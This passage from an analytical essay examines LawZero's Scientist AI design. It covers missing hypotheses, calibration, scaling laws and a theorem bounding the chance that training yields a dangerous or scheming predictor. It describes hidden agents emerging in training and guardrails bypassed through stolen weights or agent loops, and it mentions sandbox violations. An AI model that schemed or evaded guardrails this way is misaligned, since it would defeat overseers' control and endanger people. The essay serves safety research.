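LawZero's rule that safety questions must carry a minimum share of the training weight makes such errors easier to see. Suppose the ten questions are among 1,000 safety questions that together carry 10% of the weight. The average then rises by 0.0016 nats, a hundred times as much. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues require the safety set to include every question whose answer could change the probability of the specified harm. But developers who haven't thought of corrosion could easily leave out the coolant questions.

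### The search for missing hypotheses

In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to someone with impaired sight trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each place represents a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. The person can guess where to look from the mountains already found, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every point.

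The main reason to use a neural network for the search is that it can guess where undiscovered modes, or peaks of high probability, are. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) gives an example with three known modes that seem to lie on a grid. A network that has learned the pattern could guess the position of a fourth. If the modes follow no pattern, the network has to find each one by chance.

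Bengio's first remedy is to take some of the training hypotheses from a second, more exploratory generator. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on generative flow networks (GFlowNets). *Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Generative Flow Networks* (2023) illustrates the problem the remedy addresses with an example in which standard training fails to find every mode. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) argues that earlier exploration methods mostly find modes close to those the network already generates. It adds a second network, the teacher, that steers training toward objects on which the first network's error is large. This improved mode coverage in the paper's experiments. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) lists several newer methods that are similar, including one that trains a series of samplers, each on whatever its predecessors missed.

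*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote, explains why adding more of the same computation helps so little. If the current network reaches a mode with probability ε, finding it takes about 1/ε samples. Suppose the path to a mode has five steps, and the network makes the necessary choice 1% of the time at each one. Then ε is 10⁻¹⁰, and the search takes about ten billion samples. Doubling the number of processors would halve the search time, but a sixth such step would make it a hundred times longer.

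Their method trains up to 64 networks in parallel and uses a classifier to assign each one a region to cover. They tested it on a genomic design task with 1,024 optimal solutions. With 64 networks, the stronger of the method's two versions found 39% of the solutions. Independent networks found 31%, partly because they kept finding the same ones, and networks that shared every update found 20%.

Younis and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so these figures show how best to divide a fixed budget, not what a larger one would achieve. In another test, where the modes were few, tiny and far apart, additional networks did not help any method. Searching for a single overlooked hazard is more like this test than like the genomic task.

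Bengio's second remedy is to make the network consider every theory that people have already proposed. These theories get a higher prior because each can be described briefly by its reference. Pointing to one entry in an encyclopedia of a million takes about 20 bits, so a theory that takes 500 bits to write out in full would have a prior about 2⁴⁸⁰ times higher if the encyclopedia contained it. The network would still have to translate human theories into its own language for hypotheses and score them accurately. If it could, Bengio argues, it would miss only theories that people have also missed.

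This protects against known hazards more than against new ones. Bengio notes that if one network both proposes actions and checks them, any theory it lacks is missing from both tasks. Such an agent couldn't deliberately exploit a mechanism missing from its theories, though it could still trigger it by accident. But LawZero also wants its guardrail to check other developers' agents, which may have learned mechanisms that the guardrail hasn't.

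### Experiments with nearly exact posteriors

Comparing an approximation with the exact posterior of a modern neural network usually takes too much compute. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) came unusually close to making this comparison. Its experiments are now five years old and used small networks, but they directly tested what happens when researchers use a huge amount of compute to match a posterior.

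In these experiments, each hypothesis was one complete setting of a network's weights. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method whose samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. They ran it on 512 specialized chips and averaged the predictions of the 720 settings they collected. Even then, the method had not fully converged. Separate runs agreed closely on most predictions but differed in some individual weights.

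On new photographs of the same kind, this average was more accurate than every method they tried that used less compute, including an ensemble of 50 ordinarily trained networks. When they corrupted the photographs in 16 ways, at five levels of severity, the near-exact posterior came last. At the highest levels, even a single ordinary network outperformed it.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained this in a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their value is zero. Any weight that multiplies a corner pixel has no effect during training. The data therefore provide no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior, which is a spread of random values. If noise later brightens a corner, the network multiplies that brightness by random weights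 and passes the result on. Ordinary training, by contrast, penalizes large weights, which pushes the unused ones to zero, so the network ignores the corner.

The same thing happens with any linear combination of inputs that stays constant throughout the training data. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the near-exact posterior was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although it was over five percentage points more accurate on clean ones. Many Bayesian methods that use less compute avoid the problem because they build on ordinary training and keep its tendency toward small weights.

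In this case, more compute brought the predictions closer to those of the exact posterior, which were themselves unreliable on unfamiliar data. Methods that used less compute approximated the posterior less closely, but their errors made the predictions more reliable on such data. Izmailov and colleagues addressed the problem by designing a prior that keeps weights small wherever the training data don't vary. This prior made the posterior competitive with ensembles of ordinary networks, although it still did worse than a single ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast.

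The result doesn't transfer directly to a Scientist AI. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues reject a posterior over network weights and instead propose a single network that generates causal theories. Their prior favors short theories, which should help. A theory in which the corner pixels matter by some arbitrary amount takes more bits to write than one that ignores them. But a short theory can still be wrong about conditions that never appear in the data, and whether the prior helps needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

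### Calibration in large language models

LawZero hasn't yet provided such an experiment. The only experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page in November 2026 didn't measure how closely a predictor matches a posterior. The evidence at larger scale comes from ordinary language models, and much of it concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to be true.

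Scale seems to improve calibration. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), a test of numerical estimation under uncertainty, larger models and models trained to reason tended to be better calibrated, though no family of models was best in every domain. The training objective also matters. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that training with proper scores, penalties that are lowest on average when the model gives the correct probability, substantially improved both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. After this training, models did as well answering immediately as they did after reasoning in writing.

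That is encouraging for LawZero, whose objective would also reward correct probabilities. But a proper score compares a forecast with a known answer, which many of a Scientist AI's most important hypotheses lack.

More training on the same data can also make calibration worse. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) trained models on materials science data and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. After one pass through the data, calibration error barely depended on that share. After three or five passes, the error in the model gpt-oss-20b grew with the share of one-off facts. An objective whose only optimum is the posterior shouldn't reward this kind of overfitting, so the result supports LawZero's criticism of ordinary training.

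*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, a property that LawZero's design depends on more directly. Suppose a model thinks a news source is 70% likely to be careful, and that the source's latest claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if it is careless. The claim's probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. Potash asked seven frontier models for each number separately and checked whether each model's direct answer for the claim matched the value calculated from its other answers. None of the models had received LawZero's training.

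The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average discrepancies of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were less consistent. Their average discrepancies were equal but had different causes. Potash included three wordings of some questions. GLM's discrepancies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Many of Gemini's persisted across wordings, and asking again wouldn't remove those.

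A predictor can be consistent and still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own calculations by 0.08 in log-odds, but from the correct answers by 0.34. A missing hypothesis could be especially hard to detect by checking for consistency, because a predictor that left the corrosion theory out of both its direct answer and its explanation would still be perfectly consistent about the coolant.

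### Margins, abstention and extra sampling

Bengio and colleagues expect a trained predictor to make some errors, and they propose several ways for the scaffold to allow for them, including a safety margin. If the designers accept risks of up to 1% and the predictor is always within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, the guardrail can stay within that limit by approving only actions with a predicted risk below 0.7%. In the 2026 safety case, they state the general rule. If the predictor's error is at most δ on all but a share β of questions, then for the other questions, a prediction between l + δ and h − δ guarantees that the posterior lies between l and h.

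The 2025 plan suggests estimating δ with existing statistical methods for measuring a trained network's errors. These methods suit inexact probabilities well, but developers also need to know that the exceptions are harmless. In the earlier calculation, only ten questions, or 1 in 100,000, got badly wrong answers, but those ten could be the only dangerous ones. Covering them would take a margin of 49 percentage points, and with a 1% threshold, even a one-point margin would make the guardrail block everything.

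Abstention, or declining to answer when uncertainty is large, requires a signal that an answer is unreliable. Potash's consistency check is one possible signal, because it doesn't require the right answer. Depending on the model, direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the check showed a large discrepancy than when it showed a small one. Unfamiliarity is another possible signal. In pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar kind of photograph, Izmailov and colleagues' near-exact posterior was less confident about the unfamiliar one roughly 86% to 88% of the time. Neither signal is certain to reveal a missing hypothesis, because a predictor that lacks the hypothesis can still be confident and consistent.

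Abstaining also helps only when withholding an answer is safe. The 2026 safety case assumes that nothing happens when the system withholds an answer, and Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. For an agent that is already acting, such as one controlling the factory's cooling system, developers have to specify a safe fallback, because stopping could cause the accident.

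The system can also spend more compute on high-stakes questions. In 2024, Bengio proposed sampling theories on the assumption that harm occurs, which directs the search toward dangerous ones. Suppose the network gives the corrosion theory a weight of 1%, with a 50% chance of a leak, and all its other theories put the chance at 0.01%. Ordinary sampling produces the corrosion theory once in 100 tries. Among samples that assume a leak, its share is

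0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 98%.

Directed sampling works well for theories that the network has only moderately underrated. But if the network gives the corrosion theory a weight of one in a billion, the theory makes up only about 1 in 200,000 of the directed samples, so the search would probably still miss it. The extra sampling then has to draw theories from outside the network, such as from the scientific literature.

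A Bayesian scientist AI also needs to evaluate each theory accurately. Potash examined the cases where a model's direct answer clearly disagreed with its own step-by-step calculation. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the calculation was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the calculation had the larger average error, so using it instead of the direct answer would have made those models less accurate. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens (units of text) per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

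Finally, the scaffold has to identify which questions need extra compute. If it relies on the predictor's own risk estimate, it will miss the coolant question, because a predictor that lacks the relevant hypothesis will rate that question as routine. A fixed rule, such as extra sampling for every action that involves toxic chemicals, avoids that problem but covers only the kinds of danger its designers thought to list.

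## Capability gains before convergence and the case against steady improvement

A predictor can be useful long before it matches the posterior. A chemist would pay for a system that answered 95% of difficult questions correctly, and someone planning a crime might too. As compute grows, the system becomes more capable and people rely on it for bigger decisions, while its errors become less frequent only slowly. If the damage from each error grows faster than the error rate falls, more compute makes the system more dangerous, possibly for a long time, even if it would eventually be safe.

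### How slowly the gap closes

Nobody has measured how quickly a Scientist AI approaches its posterior, because no Scientist AI exists. Ordinary language models offer an analogy. Their loss is the average penalty, in nats per token, for the probabilities they give to the text that comes next. Some of this loss is irreducible, since even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose. The rest, the reducible loss, measures how far the model is from a perfect predictor of text, much as the Scientist AI's residual error measures how far Q is from P_n.

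Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion weights. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. At that split, the two fractions stay in a constant ratio as the budget grows, which gives

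reducible loss ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the original data from the colors of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the 2022 fitting program had stopped too early, which the 2022 team confirmed. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes a newer fit to 217 of the Chinchilla runs. For comparison, *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits the same formula to a model trained on biological data from about 200 million cells. The last two columns below follow from the published exponents.

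| Fit | α | β | γ | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with five outlying runs restored | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.196 | 35 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.199 | 33 times |
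| *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 8 times |

Ability can improve a great deal while this gap barely narrows. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and a quarter as much text. According to the 2024 formula, Gopher's reducible loss was about 0.175 nats and Chinchilla's about 0.157, a reduction of one tenth. Yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Halving the remaining 0.157 would take 49 times Chinchilla's compute and would lower its total loss by only 4%. (These figures extrapolate well beyond the size of the models behind the formula.)

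Extrapolation from such curves is unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fitted each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Within each set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Better fitting may not remove the ambiguity. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

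The standard formula itself may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival formula on several collections of runs. In one collection, when both were fitted to the full set of training runs, they had similar errors at the most distant points, although the rival was more accurate at nearer ones. When both were fitted only to a restricted, L-shaped set, the standard formula's error at the most distant points was about six times the rival's.

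The analogy is also limited because language models improve partly through new text from their developers, whereas a Scientist AI would approach a fixed target by scoring ever more hypotheses against the same data. Hu and colleagues give a much faster rate for generative flow networks, in which four times as many steps halve the error that training can remove. But this rate assumes that training keeps sampling the hypotheses on which the network is wrong. The language-model figures make slow convergence plausible, but they do not establish a rate for LawZero's design.

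### A toy model of expected harm

Suppose that the number of errors falls as C^(−a) and the average harm per error grows as C^b. Then

expected harm ∝ C^(−a) × C^b = C^(b − a),

which falls with compute only if a is greater than b. The following table uses invented exponents, a = 0.15 and b = 0.3, although this value of a is close to the 2022 figure for γ. Each quantity starts at 1.

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
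|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Harm per error | 1 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 63 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 1.41 | 2.8 | 7.9 |

Ten times as much compute removes 29% of the errors but doubles the harm from each one, so expected harm rises by 41%.

Harm per error can't grow forever. If it stopped growing at 10,000 units of compute, expected harm would peak there at about four times its starting level, then decline, returning to its starting level only at 100 million units. Until then, the system would be more dangerous than it was at the start, even though it would be safe in the limit. If some errors never disappeared, for example because the network's form couldn't represent the posterior, expected harm would settle above zero and could stay above its starting level.

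Several things affect a, including the network, the sampling method and the subject. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the standard formula to models of particle collisions and finds a much smaller β than for language. Since γ is always smaller than both α and β, a small β means slow progress. If β were 0.1, halving the reducible loss would take more than 1,000 times the compute. Slow improvement also occurs without human language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that power laws describe the loss of models trained on random walks nearly as well as they describe the loss of models trained on text.

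The value of a also depends on which errors one counts. Suppose that 99% of errors are routine and fall with an exponent of 0.3, while 1% come from missed hypotheses and don't fall. After a thousandfold increase in compute, total errors have fallen by 87%, but errors from missed hypotheses are as common as before.

The value of b depends mostly on how people use the system. Suppose more compute halves the error rate on every kind of question, from 1% to 0.5% on routine questions and from 20% to 10% on hard ones. If 5% of the questions people ask the weaker system are hard, its average error rate is 1.95%. If people trust the stronger system with harder work, so that half of its questions are hard, its average error rate is 5.25%. The stronger system makes mistakes more often even though it is better at every kind of question, and mistakes on hard questions may also do more damage.

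In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues expect losing control of an AI agent to become more harmful as compute grows, because abilities such as designing bioweapons or controlling robots would let it do more damage. A predictor without goals wouldn't use those abilities on its own initiative. But if people relied on it to approve laboratory work or a robot's actions, its mistakes could become more serious for the same reason.

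Unlike a, b is largely within a developer's control. A developer who gave a guardrail the same narrow job at every size could keep b near zero, and any steady fall in errors would then reduce expected harm. Commercial use is likely to raise b, because people usually pay for a larger system to give it more demanding work.

### Closer to the posterior and less safe

The toy model assumes that errors fall steadily. Even that assumption can fail for a single decision. Suppose an AI agent wants to switch off a backup sensor at a dam, and a guardrail blocks any action with a predicted probability of harm of 0.05 or more. There are four hypotheses about how the dam behaves:

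| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.40 |

The exact probability of harm is 0.875 × 0.01 + 0.125 × 0.40 ≈ 0.059, so the guardrail blocks the action if the predictor is perfect. It also blocks the action if the predictor is untrained and outputs 0.5 for everything. But a half-trained predictor that has learned the first three hypotheses and not the fourth outputs 0.01, so the guardrail lets the agent switch off the sensor.

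The half-trained predictor is much closer to the right answer than the untrained one. Its error is 0.049 rather than 0.441, and its KL divergence is 0.06 nats rather than 0.47. More training improved accuracy on both measures but made the decision worse. The untrained predictor is cautious only because it blocks everything, so nobody would want to use it, but a developer who replaced it with the half-trained one would lose that protection.

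A training objective could penalize the omission more heavily by comparing the weights of the hypotheses instead of the final answers. By this measure, an untrained predictor that gives the four hypotheses equal weight is 0.17 nats from the posterior, while one that gives the fourth hypothesis only 1%, and divides the rest correctly, is worse at 0.21 nats. This favors objectives that score explanations. But a predictor that gives the fourth hypothesis 10% instead of 12.5% is only 0.003 nats away, and its answer is 0.049, just low enough to let the action through. A safety margin of one percentage point would fix this case. Catching the predictor that missed the hypothesis altogether would require a margin of four points, and the guardrail would then block every action with a predicted risk of 1%.

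The example uses a fixed limit on the probability of harm, as the 2025 plan does. LawZero's 2026 guardrail instead compares the odds of harm with and without the proposed release. An untrained predictor that answers 0.5 in both cases shows no increase, so this guardrail releases everything. Bengio and colleagues suggest in their 2026 safety case that starting the network near 0.5 makes it less likely to underestimate harm, because a dangerous underestimate requires a much lower probability. This helps a guardrail with a fixed limit, but not one that uses only the difference between two estimates. The dam example no longer shows a decline under the comparison rule, because the guardrail allows the release with both the untrained and the half-trained predictor. A decline can still occur when a false theory of harm causes the guardrail to block an action early in training and further training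 removes that theory, as in the pesticide example.

Bengio and colleagues present a result about statements that the data can prove true or false, then immediately remark that the error rate need not fall monotonically. These statements have definite answers, unlike most questions about future harm, and even for them Bengio and colleagues promise improvement only in the limit.

### Precedents in machine learning

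In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues found that errors on new examples could fall, rise and then fall again as networks grew or trained longer. The peak came near the point where a network could only just fit all its training examples, including mislabeled ones. Fitting the mislabeled examples distorts the function that a network of that size learns, whereas a larger network can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother fit.

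A 2020 follow-up, *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the right penalty on large weights removes the peak in certain linear problems. In Bayesian terms, that penalty is a prior that favors small weights. This is encouraging for LawZero because it suggests that a method with a suitable prior can avoid this setback. However, the result applies to simple models whose best solution a computer can calculate exactly.

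Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) also found that larger language models could do worse. They tested models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, and the largest models were generally the least truthful because they had learned common misconceptions better. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023, then collected eleven tasks on which performance fell as models grew.

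Many of those declines didn't last. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested models trained with up to five times as much compute as those in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on only four of the eleven tasks. On six others, it fell and then recovered. Wei and colleagues suggested that medium-sized models were good enough to solve an easier, misleading version of the task, while the largest could ignore that version. The half-trained guardrail has a similar problem. It has learned enough about the common hypotheses to be confident but hasn't yet learned to include the rare one.

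These models are several generations old, and none was trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The TruthfulQA result arguably supports LawZero's case against training models to imitate people. For the claim about Scientist AI, the results show only that average loss can improve while performance on a particular kind of question declines, and that testing a few model sizes is not enough to tell whether the decline will reverse.

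### Misuse grows with accuracy

The harms considered so far come from wrong answers, but someone who uses the system to do harm on purpose needs correct ones, so a smaller error makes this problem worse. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and its author asks the predictor how to carry out each one. If each answer is correct 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. At 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Cutting the error rate by a factor of six therefore makes the plan about twenty times more likely to succeed.

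Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 plan that bad actors could turn the Scientist AI into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes. To do this, a user repeatedly asks it how to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, and adds the resulting observations to the next question. The predictor is designed to keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden agent to develop inside it. But the user's records can supply that memory, and running the loop takes only a little ordinary code.

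The guardrail doesn't prevent this if the user can bypass it. In LawZero's design, the guardrail is part of the scaffold, outside the predictor, so anyone who steals the network's weights can leave it out. The stolen predictor would be as accurate as the original, so each increase in compute would make the weights more valuable to a thief and more important to protect.

Bengio and colleagues propose to deal with misuse through technical guardrails, security measures and law. They concede that regulations and treaties can reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that a hostile actor builds a dangerous agent. They also suggest that people may one day need a safe, agentic superintelligence to defend themselves against a rogue system, and that a Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether a safe one is possible. On this view, a non-agentic predictor may be only a stage on the way to agents,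 and those agents could be dangerous even if the predictor is safe.

An honest user could also end up with an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* describes someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a series of steps that include building an AI agent to work on the problem. A weak predictor couldn't give useful instructions for this, but a strong one might, and its advice could be accurate. The guardrail should withhold such an answer if it predicts enough harm, which depends on whether its designers' definition of harm covers the agent the user would build.

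The same critic expects a system that can't explore the world to fall behind competitors that can. If so, its owners would have a growing incentive to add agency. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases or run simulations without making the predictor agentic. They would allow a tool only where it reduces the error on the current question, and any trained component that chose tools would have to be scored on better accuracy, not on effects in the world. This would narrow the gap with agents, but owners would still be tempted to let the system act, particularly for tasks that require action, such as running a business.

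### How the proponents can respond

A developer can keep a half-trained guardrail in the laboratory, where it is harmless, and add compute until it passes its tests. This works well for a temporary decline in safety within one training run, provided that the tests include the missing hypothesis. It helps less across a series of products, because each finished system goes into use, and any of them could be at the point where added compute has made the guardrail less safe.

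Developers can also limit what a powerful system knows. Bengio and colleagues suggest in the 2025 plan that a general Scientist AI could train smaller systems that each specialize in one field of science. A specialist in materials might keep most of the accuracy its users need while knowing little about disease, so its mistakes would do less harm and it would be less useful to a criminal. The general system would still need protection, though.

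Another response is to compare the predictor with an agent instead of with its own earlier versions. In the toy model, suppose an agent's errors do as much harm as the predictor's but don't become less common as compute grows. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the agent's expected harm is 7.9 times its starting level and the predictor's is 2.8 times. If they started out equally dangerous, the predictor is safer at every larger amount of compute, even though both have become more dangerous. This comparison depends on the agent's error rate staying constant, and the recent fall in sandbox violations between Anthropic's models gives some reason to doubt that it will.

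Bengio and colleagues also argue that limited compute discourages hidden agents. A network never has enough compute to answer every question perfectly. If it also had to work out a long-term plan to take over, it would have less capacity for ordinary predictions, and training would penalize the lost accuracy. This is plausible when capacity is scarce, but the argument weakens as the network grows. A plan that takes up a tenth of a small network's capacity might take up a thousandth of a much larger one's. Added compute therefore weakens this safeguard, and the proponents have to rely more on their other arguments, such as that the prior favors short theories and that training doesn't reward scheming.

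They respond most directly by setting aside honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, and asking only whether training is likely to produce a predictor with a dangerous pattern of errors. The argument may then not cover the guardrail that missed one hypothesis about the dam, even though that mistake could cause a flood. For the remaining dangers, they offer LawZero's bound on danger at every stage of training, which doesn't require the errors to shrink steadily.

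## LawZero's bound on danger at every stage of training

A network with random weights has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal takes many coordinated choices that chance rarely produces. The posterior that training aims for has no goals either. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore placed the difficulty in the middle of training, when a network might pick up goals. Bengio and colleagues responded in their 2026 safety case with a theorem that limits the probability of a dangerous predictor at every step of training. The theorem holds even if the predictor is inaccurate and isn't improving. It assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among untrained networks with the same loss, and that training doesn't make them much more common.

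### Training without regard to consequences

The argument starts from consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues define both as a rule for programmers and as a mathematical condition. The rule forbids programmers from favoring a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired.

The mathematical condition uses the relabelings σ from the indifference test, which swap futures that the prior treats alike. Write σQ for the predictor that treats each future as Q treats its swapped counterpart. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

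J(σQ) = J(Q) and P(σQ → σQ′) = P(Q → Q′),

where P(Q → Q′) is the probability that one training step turns Q into Q′.

An invariant objective gives each predictor the same score when heads and tails are swapped. It therefore can't give one of two equally accurate predictors a higher score for making a coin more likely to land heads when its answers are released. An objective that did this would have to give the other predictor the higher score after the swap, so its scores would change.

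The condition also applies to the random walk described earlier, in which a counter moves up with whatever probability the system announces, between 25% and 75%. A predictor that steers the counter toward 5 announces 75% when the counter is at 3 and when it is at −3, while its mirror image, which steers toward −5, announces 25% at both. Consequence-invariant training must score the two equally. If the starting weights make any predictor and its mirror image equally likely, training will produce as many predictors that steer toward 5 as toward −5. It could still produce many of both, because the condition prevents training from favoring one future over another but doesn't limit how many predictors have a preference.

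As before, the condition doesn't rule out a preference for 0. Bengio and colleagues fix this in a second version, where the counter moves around a ring and a random offset sets its starting position after release. All positions are then interchangeable, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any one of them.

Few real outcomes are this symmetrical. Under the prior, "the operators keep control" and "the operators lose control" aren't interchangeable, so no relabeling simply swaps them. Bengio and colleagues point out that future random noise can always be reshuffled, which guarantees many relabelings. But these relabelings protect against steering only if the predictor's query language can express the swapped events, and the paper doesn't analyze how often it can. The condition is also hard to check by testing a network's answers.

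In practice, much depends on the rule for programmers. One way to follow it is to split the objective into one part that trains the predictor's explanations of the past and another that trains its forecasts based on those explanations. A barrier in the code stops errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this arrangement satisfies the mathematical condition.

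### Loss bands and the theorem

A predictor's loss is its value of J. Training lowers the loss, so comparing trained networks with untrained ones regardless of loss would mix changes in accuracy with changes in danger. Bengio and colleagues separate the two by dividing the range of possible losses into narrow bands of equal width and comparing predictors within the same band.

The two quantities in the theorem are:

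- R_shell, the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the weights are random.
- C_bad, the largest factor by which training multiplies that share, in any band and at any step.

As before, a predictor is dangerous if its guarded deployment raises the log-odds of a chosen harm H by more than A_safe. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step t,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

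The probability covers everything random about training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Here is an invented case with three bands and a C_bad of 3:

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Chance that training is in this band at step t | Highest dangerous share at step t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 in a million | 20% | 3 in a million |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2 in a million | 50% | 6 in a million |
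| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 in a million | 30% | 15 in a million |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.1 in a million. The theorem's ceiling is C_bad × R_shell = 3 × 5 = 15 in a million. No set of chances can raise the average above that ceiling, because an average is never higher than its largest entry.

The general proof takes the same steps. Write ν_t for the distribution of predictors after t steps and B for a band. Then

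ν_t(dangerous) = Σ ν_t(dangerous | B) ν_t(B) ≤ Σ C_bad R_shell ν_t(B) = C_bad R_shell,

where the sums run over all bands. The inequality applies the definitions of the two factors in each band, and the last step uses the fact that the chances of being in the various bands add up to 1.

### Why the two factors might be small

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. Causing it would probably take a long period of gradual influence on each user, and the predictor would have to misjudge the risk again and again. They suppose 100 safety-critical replies to each of 100 users, which makes 10,000 misjudgments. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band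 make any given one, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

The estimate depends heavily on how many errors the harm requires. The same calculation gives one in a million for three errors and 1% for one. Bengio and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. The theorem still holds when one wrong answer about a dam causes a flood, but there is much less reason to expect R_shell to be small.

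The argument for a small C_bad is that training gives the network no signal toward danger. Bengio and colleagues compare a harmful plan to a needle in a haystack. A search finds the needle reliably only if something signals when it is getting closer, and consequence-invariant training provides no such signal. A dangerous predictor would also have to stay accurate enough elsewhere to remain in a low-loss band. Training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that training selects for.

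LawZero describes the resulting probability as "extremely small" under the paper's stated conditions. In its plain-language account, LawZero goes further and writes that this kind of training "does not produce a schemer". The theorem supports neither statement without values for the two factors, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

### The geometry of rare errors

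An appendix to the safety case replaces the two factors with four quantities for each loss band B. It bounds the dangerous share in the band at step t by

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B].

The first three terms raise the bound. K_B(t) measures how well dangerous predictors can be identified from the features that training responds to, such as the sizes of the weight updates. For example, if one predictor in a million is dangerous overall, but one in a thousand is dangerous among those with one of these features, e^K is at least 1,000. K_B^μ measures how much the choice of random starting weights already favors dangerous predictors, and N_H(B) is the number of error patterns that could produce the harm.

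The last term lowers the bound. In it, d_B is the number of independent ways predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B is the rarity each way contributes. Bengio and colleagues expect this term to outweigh the others because d_B could be astronomically large.

They work out the simplest case, in which errors are equally likely to point in any direction, like random points on a sphere. Let m be the number of directions that matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d_B of a predictor's total squared error lies in those directions. Suppose a predictor is dangerous when this share reaches v, where v is above the average. The probability of that is at most

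exp(−(d_B/2) [v log(v/a) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − a))]), with a = m/d_B.

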